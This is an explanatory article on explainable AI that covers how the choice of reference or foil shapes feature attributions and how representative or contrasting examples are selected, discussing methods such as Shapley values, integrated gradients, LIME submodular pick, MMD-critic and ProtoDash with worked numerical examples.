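# Choosing Representative and Contrasting Examples to Explain Model Predictions

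## What it means to explain one prediction against another

Machine-learning models turn an input, such as a loan application, a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a score, a label or the next word. Modern models carry out so many operations that inspecting their parameters rarely shows why they produced a particular output. Explainable AI develops methods for finding such reasons afterwards. Many of these methods explain one prediction at a time, and the explanation depends on what the prediction is compared with. For example, the reasons a bank's model turned down an applicant look different depending on whether the analyst compares that applicant with the average customer, someone who only just got a loan, or an imaginary person with no income. Analysts also cannot review every prediction, so they have to pick a few that represent the rest.

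### Feature attribution and the reference

Features are the separate pieces of an input, such as an applicant's income, a pixel, or a word. A feature attribution gives each feature a score that measures how much it contributed to one prediction. The explained instance is the input that received that prediction.

Linear models, which multiply each feature by a fixed weight and add up the results, seem to need no special method. If $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$, then feature $i$ apparently contributes $w_i x_i$. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, point out that this answer holds only against an input of all zeros. The general answer is

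$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - r_i)$$

where $r$ is the reference: the input, or set of inputs, with which the analyst compares the explained instance. Papers in the field also call it the baseline or the background data. Until someone fixes $r$, the formula allows any number of different attributions, which is why Mamalakis and colleagues call the task ill-defined. The difficulty already appears in a plain weighted sum, so the complexity of neural networks is not to blame for it.

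A toy credit model awards 3 points for every 10,000 dollars of yearly income and 2 points for every year in the current job. An applicant earning 40,000 dollars a year with five years in the job gets 12 + 10 = 22 points.

| Reference | Points at the reference | Contribution of income | Contribution of years in job | Sum of contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No income, no years in job | 0 | 12 | 10 | 22 |
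| 30,000 dollars, one year in job | 11 | 3 | 8 | 11 |

Income is the more important feature when the applicant is compared with the empty application, but time in the job counts for more than twice as much as income when the comparison is with a person who earns 30,000 dollars and started the job a year ago. The arithmetic is correct in both rows, which use the same model and applicant.

Zero is often not a neutral reference, because the attributions can depend on how a feature is coded. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) explains a linear model's output for a man, using height, weight and gender as features and zeros as the reference. If the data code men as 0, gender gets an attribution of 0. If the data code men as 1, and the model's weights change so that every output stays the same, gender gets −10. A reader would conclude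 from the first coding that being male made no difference, and from the second that it lowered the prediction. With the average person as the reference, the attribution no longer depends on the coding.

Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, distinguish attribution methods that let the user choose the reference from those that build any reference into the algorithm. Someone who uses the second kind still makes a comparison, perhaps without knowing which one. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey the main families of methods and conclude that every attribution depends on assumptions about the reference. They want studies to report the reference along with the scores.

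### Shapley values and integrated gradients

In a linear model, each feature's contribution is independent of the other features. Most models have joint effects, so an explanation method needs a rule for dividing these effects among the features.

The Shapley value comes from game theory. Chen and colleagues illustrate it with a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up for work: an employee's share is the average amount by which profit rises when that employee joins the people already there. In a model, features take the employees' place. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, describe the version with a single reference. Start from the reference, switch its features one at a time and in random order to the values of the explained instance, and note how far the output moves at each switch. The Shapley value of a feature is its average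 marginal contribution over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr], \qquad v(S) = f(x_S;\, r_{N \setminus S})$$

Here $N$ is the set of all features, and $v(S)$ is the output for a hybrid input that takes the features in $S$ from the explained instance and the rest from the reference. SHAP, the best-known software for computing these values, goes back to Lundberg and Lee (2017). *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* fills in the missing features with averages over data instead of values from one reference.

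Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, works with gradients, the rates at which the output changes as each feature changes slightly. A gradient at the explained instance alone can mislead. Suppose the output climbs from 0 to 1 as a feature goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, and the feature would get no credit for a rise it entirely produced. The remedy is to travel in a straight line from the reference to the explained instance and accumulate the gradients on the way:

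$$\phi_i = (x_i - r_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(r + \alpha (x - r)\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Both methods satisfy completeness, the requirement that the attributions sum to the output at the explained instance minus the output at the reference:

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(r)$$

This property also holds for the rows of the credit table (22 − 0 and 22 − 11). The literature calls it efficiency or local accuracy.

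Completeness fixes the total credit but not how it is divided among the features. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that returns the smaller of two features. Between a reference of (0, 0) and an explained instance of (1, 3), the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients credits the whole increase to the first feature, which is the smaller one all along the line between the two inputs, whereas the Shapley value gives each feature half. They admit that preferring either result is "somewhat subjective". If the reference is (1, 0) instead, its output is still 0, but only the second feature differs between the two inputs, so both methods must give that feature all the credit. Under integrated gradients, changing the reference has therefore moved all the credit from the first feature to the second.

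### Fact, foil and the Difference Condition

An attribution divides up the difference between two outputs, so it explains why the model gave one output rather than the other, even if the question mentioned only one. Philosophers found the same structure in ordinary explanation decades ago. A common example is the bank robber Willie Sutton, who supposedly told a journalist that he robbed banks because that was where the money was. His answer explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the journalist wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than leading an honest life.

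A contrastive question has the form "why P rather than Q?", where P is the fact and Q the foil. For a model, the fact is the output it gave and the foil is the alternative output named in the question. The philosopher Peter Lipton's Difference Condition (1990), quoted in Miller's *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), requires an answer to cite a cause of P together with "the absence of a corresponding event in the history of not-Q". For example, Smith's untreated syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis, a late complication of syphilis, provided that Jones did not have syphilis.

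In *Making a Difference*, Lipton argues for the Difference Condition by rejecting two rivals. The first says that we explain the fact by itself and then observe that it ruled out the foil. This fails for Smith and Jones, because Smith's illness did nothing to protect Jones. The second, from David Lewis, says that we should cite a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil. Lewis went to Monash University in 1979 rather than to Oxford because Monash invited him. If Oxford had invited him too, the Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test, because it would never have caused a trip to Oxford, but it would no longer explain his choice. The Difference Condition gives the right result because it requires the corresponding event, here the Oxford invitation, to be absent.

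On this account, a cause can explain an outcome against one foil but not against another. A drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than in other years. It does not explain why India had a famine when another country with the same drought did not, but India's lack of food reserves might. The credit table shows the same effect in numbers, since income ranked first against one reference and time in the job ranked first against the other.

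Lipton concedes that his account does not define when two events correspond and gives no rule for cases that differ in several ways, some pushing towards the effect and some against it. Attribution methods handle several differences by giving each one a signed number. But these numbers describe how the model responds to its inputs, and Sarpong and Commey warn that treating them as causes in the world requires assumptions that studies rarely state.

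Models are easier to explain than diseases in one respect, because an analyst can copy an input, change one feature and run the model again. This comes quite close to the kind of comparison Lipton considers ideal. He would ideally compare Smith with Smith as he would have been without paresis. Nobody can observe that person, so Lipton settles for comparing Smith with Jones, a real person who resembles him. Whatever the two share then stays fixed, including similarities nobody has noticed.

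### Guessing a foil that nobody stated

People seldom name the foil when they ask why. *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) examined how listeners infer it. Two hundred people in the United States read 15 short vignettes, three variants of each of five scenarios. In one scenario, Sally opens a window in a hot room, and someone asks why. A group of 51 chose, from three options, the contrast the questioner had in mind. Three other groups of about 50 each judged the alternatives without interpreting a question. One group picked what could happen next, before learning the outcome; another picked the alternative most similar to what happened; and the last picked what could have happened instead.

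Judgments of what could have happened instead, which the study calls hindsight expectation, accounted for 67% of the variation in people's choice of foil, compared with 37% for similarity and 33% for prior expectation. The measures are correlated (0.86 between prior and hindsight expectation), so their separate weights in a joint model should be interpreted cautiously. In a second analysis, of individual choices, hindsight expectation again predicted much better than the other two, and prior expectation predicted worse than treating the three options as equally likely. These results suggest that the foil people have in mind is often not the alternative most similar to what happened.

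Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same task to four language models, sampling 50 answers per vignette and condition. The models' most frequent choice matched the most frequent human choice in 12 of 15 vignettes for Llama-3.1-70B, 10 for GPT-5.2, 6 for Mistral-7B and 5 for Qwen2.5-7B. The last two results are about what guessing among three options would give. In the analysis of individual choices, none of a model's own judgments about the alternatives predicted its choice of foil better than chance. The models had to reply with a single letter, without reasoning first, and both people and models chose from ready-made options. Even so, the results suggest stating the foil when putting a question to a chatbot, which is easy to do.

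### The choices an analyst makes

Before computing any attribution, someone must choose which instance to explain. An auditor may have time to examine only ten of a bank's hundred thousand decisions. Ten ordinary refusals will give the auditor a different picture of the model from ten borderline ones, even if every explanation is accurate.

The analyst then needs something to compare each of those decisions with. A reference provides the values that the attribution formulas subtract, and it can have any output. A contrast instance is an input that differs little from the explained instance but gets a different output. Miller cites a study of intensive-care clinicians, some of whom wanted to see past patients with similar symptoms but not necessarily the same diagnosis. One input can serve as both reference and contrast instance. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability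 methods* (2025), a paper on medical data, uses an altered version of the input with a different outcome as the reference for integrated gradients. The stated reason is that subtracting one image from the other shows where they differ, but not which differences influenced the model.

The analyst can also name an alternative output to compare with the prediction. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, use a classifier that reads short biographies and predicts an occupation. Almost any medical word in a biography could explain why the model chose dentist rather than accountant, but most of those words would not explain why it chose dentist rather than surgeon. Their method focuses on the gap between the model's score for the predicted label (the fact) and its score for the alternative (the foil), so evidence that supports both equally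 cancels out. Many popular techniques do not make this comparison. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) classes integrated gradients among the methods that identify support for the predicted label without reference to any other.

These last two choices, the foil and the reference, are easy to confuse because in some models the reference also serves as the foil. A classifier has a list of labels that can serve as foils, but a model that predicts a number, such as a temperature, does not. Mamalakis and colleagues observe that the reference then has to supply the "as opposed to" part of the question.

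### Representativeness and closeness

Representativeness is how well a few chosen instances stand for a larger set, under a stated criterion. The criterion matters because ten loan files can match the average income of all applicants and still leave out everyone who is self-employed. The same issue arises in choosing a reference to compare a prediction against. In an example that Miller takes from the philosopher Germund Hesslow, a dropped cigarette explains a barn fire and oxygen does not, because ordinary barns contain oxygen too. The explanation therefore depends largely on which barns count as ordinary. An average may be a poor reference because it may not match any real case. Chen and colleagues note that the mean of a gender variable is half male and half female, a value that never occurs in the data. A prototype avoids this problem because it is a real data point chosen to stand for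 many others. A reference made up of many real cases, such as all of a bank's past applicants, avoids it too.

Closeness is how little two instances differ, under a stated distance or count of changes. Close comparisons are useful because, as with Smith and Jones, whatever two cases share cannot account for the difference between them. In the formulas above, a feature with the same value in the explained instance and in a single reference therefore gets an attribution of zero, so a close comparison produces a short list of candidate reasons. How close two inputs are depends on the measure. For example, one variant of the credit applicant might have 5,000 dollars less income, and another might have one year less in the job. Both are equally close to the original by a count of changed features, but under a distance, their relative closeness depends on how many dollars the analyst treats as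 equal to a year.

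## Choosing which predictions to show a person

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) formalizes the auditor's choice of which predictions to examine as the problem of selecting B instances to show someone who is willing to read B explanations. Its method, submodular pick, looks for instances whose explanations together cover as many of the model's important features as possible, so it needs an explanation of every instance before it can choose any.

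### LIME and the explanation matrix

The explanations come from LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which the same paper introduced. To explain why a classifier put a text in a certain class, LIME makes thousands of copies of the text with random words deleted and runs the classifier on each copy. It then fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from the presence or absence of each word. Copies closer to the original get more weight in the fit, with a copy at distance $D$ weighted by $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where the kernel width $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls off. The linear model may use at most $K$ words, and their coefficients are the feature attributions. For photographs, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words.

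Submodular pick collects the results in an explanation matrix $W$, with a row for each instance and a column for each feature. The entry $W_{ij}$ is the absolute value of feature $j$'s coefficient in the explanation of instance $i$, or zero if the explanation does not use that feature. For text, the importance of a feature across the whole collection is

$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i |W_{ij}|}$$

Because of the square root, a feature with four times the total weight of another has only twice its importance. The coverage of a set of instances $V$ is the total importance of all features that appear in at least one of their explanations:

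$$c(V) = \sum_j \mathbb{1}\bigl[\exists\, i \in V : W_{ij} > 0\bigr]\, I_j$$

Representativeness here means coverage of features. Each feature counts once, however many of the chosen explanations contain it, so adding a second instance with the same explanation as the first does not increase coverage.

### A worked example with five instances

Finding the set with the highest coverage is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for every large collection. Ribeiro and colleagues instead use a greedy algorithm, which starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the instance that raises coverage most until the set contains B instances.

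Suppose there are five documents, five words and a budget of two, and every entry of $W$ is 0 or 1. Word 2 appears in four explanations, word 3 in two and the others in one each, so $I = (1,\ 2,\ 1.41,\ 1,\ 1)$, which sums to 6.41.

| Instance | Words in its explanation | Gain in round 1 | Gain in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2, 3 | 3.41 | already chosen |
| 3 | 2, 3 | 3.41 | 0 |
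| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 4, 5 | 2 | 2 |

Instances 2 and 3 tie in the first round. If the algorithm picks instance 2, instance 3 would add no coverage, and instance 5, which was among the weakest candidates in the first round, becomes the best choice. Instances 2 and 5 together cover 5.41 of the total 6.41, missing only word 1, and no other pair covers more.

Greedy selection does not always find the best set of instances, but it reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. The proof relies on submodularity, which means that an instance never adds more coverage to a set than it would add to a smaller set contained in it. At any stage, adding all B instances of the best set would close the gap between the current coverage and the best coverage, so at least one of them must close at least $1/B$ of it on its own. The greedy step gains at least that much, so after B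 steps the remaining gap is at most $(1-1/B)^B$ of the best coverage, which is always less than $1/e$. For a budget of two, the same argument gives 75%. The guarantee applies only to the coverage score, and whether a high score helps anyone understand a model is an empirical question.

### Tests on text classifiers

Ribeiro and colleagues began with simulated users. They added ten artificial features to reviews of books and DVDs. Each feature appeared in 10% of the examples of one class and 20% of the other in the training and validation data, but in 10% of both classes in the test data, where it therefore carried no information about the class. They then trained pairs of random forests until they had two whose accuracy differed by at least 5% on the test data but by no more than 0.1% on the validation data, so that a user could not tell from validation accuracy which forest was better.

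The simulated user read B explanations for each forest, distrusted every artificial feature that appeared in them, and chose the forest with fewer predictions that depended on distrusted features. Over 800 runs, LIME with submodular pick found the better forest more often than any other combination, and its lead over LIME with randomly chosen instances was largest when the user saw only a few instances. The experiment favours selection methods that cover many features, because the simulated user recognises every artificial feature it sees.

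The next experiment was a harder test because it used human readers. It involved two classifiers that sort newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The first was trained on the original posts, which contain many accidental clues. For example, the header word "Posting" appears in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belong to the atheism class. The second was trained on a version with many such clues removed. The first classifier was more accurate on held-out newsgroup posts (94.0% against 88.6%), but the second was more accurate on web pages about the two subjects (69.0% against 57.3%).

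Ribeiro and colleagues showed explanations from both classifiers to people recruited online, 100 for each setting, and asked which classifier would do better in the real world. Each person saw six documents, with six highlighted words per explanation. According to *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for language, 89% chose the better classifier when submodular pick selected the documents, and 75% did when the documents were random. Guessing would give 50%, so most of the benefit came from seeing explanations at all, and submodular pick added another 14 percentage points.

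In a third experiment, people with no training in machine learning improved the worse classifier by marking words it should ignore. Ten people each read ten explanations, each with ten words. Ribeiro and colleagues retrained the classifier without the words each person had marked, showed each of the ten new versions to five more people, and then repeated the step, which produced 250 classifiers. On the way to each final classifier, people removed an average of 200 words when submodular pick chose the examples and 157 when they were chosen at random. Part of that difference is expected, because submodular pick is designed to show more different words. The classifiers cleaned with submodular pick were also more accurate on the web pages than those cleaned with random choice, which is stronger evidence that it helps.

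### The husky and wolf photographs

Ribeiro and colleagues chose the images for the paper's best-known experiment by hand, not with submodular pick. Submodular pick adds up a feature's importance across images, which requires features that recur, and a patch of one photograph has no obvious counterpart in the next. They therefore left a method for selecting images to future work.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a deliberately bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct. The two mistakes were on a husky in snow, classified as a wolf, and a wolf without snow, classified as a husky. The students answered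 questions about the classifier, then answered them again after seeing the same ten photographs with LIME explanations.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Part of this result may be due to the photographs. A model that recognises wolves and a model that recognises snow would both label a wolf in snow "wolf". Only the two errors distinguish one model from the other, and 12 students had thought of snow before they saw any explanation. A random draw from photographs like the training set, where every wolf stands in snow, would contain no such case. Ribeiro and colleagues did not vary the photographs, and no group answered the questions twice without explanations, so we cannot separate the effect of the explanations from the effects of the selection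 or a second look.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a version with separate groups. Their 242 participants studied photographs with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for new photographs shown without explanations. Half of the photographs were model errors, so that participants could not do well by simply naming the animal. After three rounds of training, the group without explanations predicted 62.9% of outputs correctly, and a group that saw uninformative heatmaps predicted 61.4%. The group with explanations from Grad-CAM, which highlights regions of an image, reached 84.1%. Two of the other five attribution methods also beat no explanation by a statistically significant margin. The study did not test LIME, but the result supports the original claim that explanations help even when everybody sees plenty of revealing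 errors.

Showing people revealing errors is not enough by itself, though. Colin and colleagues repeated the procedure with a model that confuses kit foxes with red foxes. Half the photographs again showed errors, but none of the six methods helped. The researchers suspect that the highlighted regions of the two species look too similar. A heatmap shows where the model found its evidence but not what the evidence was.

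The designers of the husky test also had the advantage of knowing about the snow. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers, some of which relied on an artificial cue, from 1 (definitely do not deploy) to 5 (definitely deploy). Among participants who had not heard about the possible cues, the median rating of the models that relied on one was 4 without explanations and 3, the midpoint of the scale, with each of the three kinds of explanation. When participants did know what to look for, only a method that tests for named concepts brought the median down to 2. Adebayo and colleagues advise anyone checking for a cue to compute attributions for inputs that contain it, but someone who doesn't suspect snow has no reason to include a husky in snow. *Explainer Divergence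 Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some methods may reveal unknown cues.

Choosing images that contain the suspected cue can also produce false alarms. In the same study, attribution methods highlighted a hospital tag on X-rays of children's hands even when the model did not rely on it. Heatmaps from four methods scored between 0.46 and 0.61 on similarity to a map that marks only the tag, where 1 means identical. Highlighted snow is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a model relies on snow, although the model in the husky test did.

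### Where coverage falls short

Even if its formula worked for images, nothing in submodular pick would have favored the two telling photographs, because the matrix $W$ doesn't record whether a prediction was correct. In the worked example, instances 2 and 3 have the same explanation, but one could be a correct prediction and the other an error. The algorithm has no rule for such ties, so which one the reader sees may depend on the order of the files. $W$ also uses absolute values, which drop the sign, so a word that is evidence for atheism in one document and against it in another counts as covered once either document is chosen.

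The choice also depends on the explainer. *Regional Explanations* (2026) points out that LIME's random sampling makes its explanations differ from run to run, and that the right kernel width is hard to determine when there are many features. Even a small change in the explanations can alter the selection. If a second run adds word 1 to the explanation of instance 4, $I_1$ rises from 1 to 1.41 and the first four instances all tie at 3.41. Starting from instance 1 or 4 now leads to a set that misses word 3 instead of word 1. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME's many variants, describes versions that sample near the boundary between classes, replace words with similar ones, or fit decision trees instead of linear models. Each could produce a different $W$, and so select different "representative" documents for the same model. The selection also depends on the importance formula.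 *NormLime* (2019) averages a feature's weights over the explanations that use it, so a rare word with a large weight can outrank a common word with a small one.

Coverage also ignores how many instances each chosen one represents. Suppose 10,000 documents have the explanation {2, 3} and a single document has {4, 5}. Words 2 and 3 then have an importance of 100 each, and words 4 and 5 an importance of 1. Once the algorithm has chosen one of the 10,000, the rest add no coverage, so it chooses the single document next and the reader sees one of each. This is useful for finding faults, since a rare fault gets as much space as a common behavior, but it gives a false idea of what the model usually does. *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) lists two well-known biases that would worsen this: people tend to neglect sample size, and they tend to overestimate how representative easily remembered examples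 are. Someone who wants to know how the model usually behaves needs a sample that matches the distribution of the data.

Finally, explaining every instance takes time. On a laptop, LIME took under three seconds to explain a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 trees, but about ten minutes to explain one by the image network Inception. At ten minutes each, a thousand photographs would take about a week to explain before the selection could begin.

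### Covering predictions instead of features

Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *EXPLAINREDUCE*, address several of these problems by changing what a chosen explanation has to cover. A LIME explanation is itself a small linear model, so it can make predictions for instances other than the one it came from. Neighbouring instances often have nearly interchangeable explanations, which suggests that a few of them could do the work of hundreds. Seppäläinen and colleagues call the selected few a proxy set. For a set $S$ of local models $g_i$, and $n$ instances $x_j$ for which the original model predicts $\hat y_j$, they define coverage as

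$$C(S, \varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\,\Bigl|\bigl\{\, j : \min_{i \in S} \ell\bigl(g_i(x_j), \hat y_j\bigr) \le \varepsilon \,\bigr\}\Bigr|$$

This is the share of instances for which at least one chosen local model comes within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the original model's prediction, with $\ell$ measuring the error. The greedy algorithm and its 63% guarantee still apply. Frequency now matters, because a local model that fits the 10,000 similar documents covers 99.99% of the collection, and covering the one unusual document adds only 0.01%. A rare fault can therefore go unnoticed.

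The variant that Seppäläinen and colleagues recommend gives equal weight to coverage and low average error. They tried the approach on twelve datasets, ranging from air quality to spam. In many cases, about five proxies approximated the original model on new data as well as the full set of 500 local explanations did, and sometimes better. Explaining a random sample of instances was enough, so there is no need to explain the whole collection first. In one case study, the original model classified particle jets as coming from quarks or gluons. Four proxies were enough to show patterns that physicists expect, such as that wider jets are more typical of gluons.

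In a direct comparison, the new method matched or beat submodular pick on error and coverage, and both ran in seconds. But the comparison used the new method's own measure, and submodular pick is not designed to find explanations that predict well for other instances. On census data, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars, a single linear model for everybody had a lower error on new people than the complete set of local explanations, although it came within the tolerance for only about 60% of the people in the training data. The new method also has to match each new person to a proxy. The experiments did this by finding the nearest training instance, so the result depends on how closeness is measured. No human readers took part, so the experiments don't show whether five sets of coefficients help a person more than six highlighted documents.

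### Choosing training examples as the explanation

The same selection problem arises when the explanation consists of examples. Influence estimators score each training document by how much it contributed to a particular language model output, and explanation systems often show the user the few documents with the highest scores. In *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) tested whether this rule is sensible.

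Their measure uses gradients, which describe how training on a text would change the model's parameters. They approximate the gradient of the explained instance with a weighted average of the chosen examples' gradients, using nonnegative weights that sum to one. The score is the ratio of the squared size of the original gradient to the squared error of the approximation, expressed in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale. A score of 0 dB means the approximation is no better than a gradient of zero, and each additional 10 dB means the squared error is ten times smaller. Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned three language models with up to about a billion parameters and explained 1,000 test instances using examples chosen from 86,600 training documents. They ranked the documents with two gradient-based influence estimators and with BM25, a search formula that measures word overlap.

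| Rule for choosing ten examples | Two influence rankings (dB) | Word-overlap ranking (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked | −22.9 and −22.3 | 22.2 |
| Mix of rank and coverage | −20.3 and −20.2 | 30.0 |
| Coverage only, within the top 100 | −19.5 and −19.3 | 15.5 |
| Random | −2.6 | −2.6 |
| Lowest-ranked | −0.1 and −0.1 | −1.0 |

Showing the most influential documents did far worse than showing random ones. Earlier work had found that influence estimators keep returning the same outliers, regardless of the instance. The least influential documents did well by comparison, but their score of just below 0 dB means that they explain essentially nothing. The scoring rule may also contribute to the gap. Since the weights must sum to one, examples with very large gradients can overshoot the target, while examples with tiny gradients stay near zero.

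Schoenegger and Roth checked the score by training each model for one step on the chosen examples and seeing whether its original output became more likely. The correlation between the score and the change in likelihood was negligible over all selections (0.09), but it was 0.58 among selections above 0 dB. The score seems informative mainly for examples that are already relevant. They did not test whether the examples help users understand the model.

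The coverage rule in the table resembles submodular pick. The rule greedily adds documents so that each of the 100 top-ranked candidates has a similar document among those chosen, and a parameter sets the weight of coverage relative to rank. With the influence rankings, coverage improved the score by two or three decibels but left it far below random choice. With the word-overlap ranking, weighting coverage and rank equally raised the score by almost eight decibels, but coverage alone lowered it by nearly seven because it passed over the most relevant documents for variety.

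## Choosing a sample that matches the whole dataset

Submodular pick gives rare explanations as much room as common ones. Other tasks, such as computing Shapley values, need a small sample with the same mix of cases as the full dataset. Averaging the model's output over tens of thousands of rows takes too long, so analysts who use SHAP usually use a random sample of rows as the reference. Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression*, found that random samples can introduce enough error to change which features look most important. Their alternative, compress then explain, chooses the sample using a measure of how much it differs from the full dataset. Earlier researchers had used the same measure to select prototypes.

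### Measuring the mismatch

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how much two sets of data differ. It relies on a kernel, a function $k(x, y)$ that scores the similarity of two instances. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, which gives identical instances a score of 1 and distant ones a score near 0. Its width sets how fast the score falls. For a dataset $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and a sample $z_1, \dots, z_m$,

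$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i, x_j) \;-\; \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i, z_j) \;+\; \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} k(z_i, z_j)$$

The first term is the average similarity within the dataset, which is the same for every sample. The middle term lowers the discrepancy when the sample resembles much of the data, and the last term raises it when the sample's members resemble one another.

The kernel defines a family of smooth functions. The MMD is equivalently the largest gap between any such function's average over the dataset and its average over the sample, which is why its name includes "maximum". The MMD suits feature attributions because Shapley values are computed from averages of a model's output.

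Suppose a dataset has three points at 0 and one at 10, and the kernel is so narrow that 0 and 10 have almost zero similarity. The squared MMD is then the sum of the squared differences between the sample's and the dataset's shares of points at 0 and at 10. The last column of the table adds a single-feature model that outputs 0 at 0 and 1 at 10. By completeness, the feature's attribution for an instance at 10 is 1 minus the average output over the references.

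| References | Share at 0 | Share at 10 | Squared MMD | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dataset | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |
| {0, 0} | 1 | 0 | 0.125 | 1 |
| {0, 10} | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 0 with weight 0.75, 10 with weight 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |

Both unweighted pairs are off by a quarter, in opposite directions, and no other pair does better. An error of this size can change how features rank. If the model had a second feature that always contributed 0.6, the original feature would rank above it with {0, 0} or the whole dataset as the reference, but below it with {0, 10}.

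MMD also depends on the kernel. A wider kernel that gives 0 and 10 a similarity of 0.9 would lower the squared MMD of both pairs to 0.0125 but would not change the errors in the attributions.

### Prototypes, criticisms and weights

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, introduced MMD-critic, which selects prototypes greedily by adding, at each step, the data point that lowers the squared MMD most. They argue that prototypes alone rarely convey a complex dataset, and that readers should also see "criticisms", points that the prototypes represent badly. MMD-critic finds them with a witness function:

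$$h(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i k(x, x_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_j k(x, z_j)$$

The function is positive where the prototypes under-represent the data and negative where they over-represent it. MMD-critic chooses criticisms where the function is far from zero in either direction, with a bonus for criticisms that differ from one another. With the prototypes {0, 0}, the function equals 0.25 at 10 and −0.25 at 0. Because the rule ignores the sign, the point at 10, which no prototype represents, scores no higher than the remaining point at 0, which is identical to the two prototypes the reader has already seen.

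The 63% guarantee for greedy selection applies here if the objective is submodular, but the proof of submodularity makes strong assumptions about the kernel. According to slides by Jitkrittum (2017) with the same title as the paper, the similarity between any two of $n$ data points must be at most about $1/n^3$, or one in a billion for a thousand points. Repeated points violate this condition. In the example above, adding the point at 10 to the single prototype {0} does not lower the squared MMD, but adding it to {0, 0} lowers it by 0.11. If the objective were submodular, adding a point to the larger set could not help more than adding it to the smaller one.

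Kim and colleagues tried the method on four people in a pilot study, whose results Jitkrittum reproduces. Each question showed images from six similar groups, such as kinds of fox, and asked which group a new image belonged to. Participants answered 87.5% of the questions correctly with prototypes and criticisms, 75% with prototypes only, 55% with randomly chosen images and 56% with all the images. They took 1.37 minutes per question with prototypes and criticisms, compared with 1.04 with prototypes only. Four people are too few to show that criticisms help, and in another user study, in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017), MMD-critic's prototypes scored higher alone (53.2) than with criticisms (50.6). Both studies tested whether people understood groups of images, rather than a model's predictions.

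Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi (2017), in *ProtoDash*, gave each prototype a weight $w_j \ge 0$, which replaces the fixed share $1/m$ in the formula:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i, x_j) - \frac{2}{n}\sum_{j} w_j \sum_i k(x_i, z_j) + \sum_{i,j} w_i w_j\, k(z_i, z_j)$$

At each step, ProtoDash scores every candidate by its average similarity to the dataset minus its weighted similarity to the prototypes already chosen. It adds the candidate with the highest score, then recalculates all the weights. In the example, each point at 0 starts with a score of 0.75 and the point at 10 with 0.25, so ProtoDash picks a point at 0 and gives it a weight of 0.75. The remaining points at 0 now score zero, so ProtoDash next picks the point at 10, with a weight of 0.25, and the discrepancy falls to zero.

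With the weights, the objective is no longer submodular, but Gurumoorthy and colleagues prove that it has a weaker version of the property, which still guarantees a fraction of the best possible score. This result holds for any symmetric positive definite kernel. ProtoDash can also choose prototypes from one dataset to represent another. When they skewed a target set of handwritten digits towards a single digit, the method picked more examples of that digit and gave them more weight.

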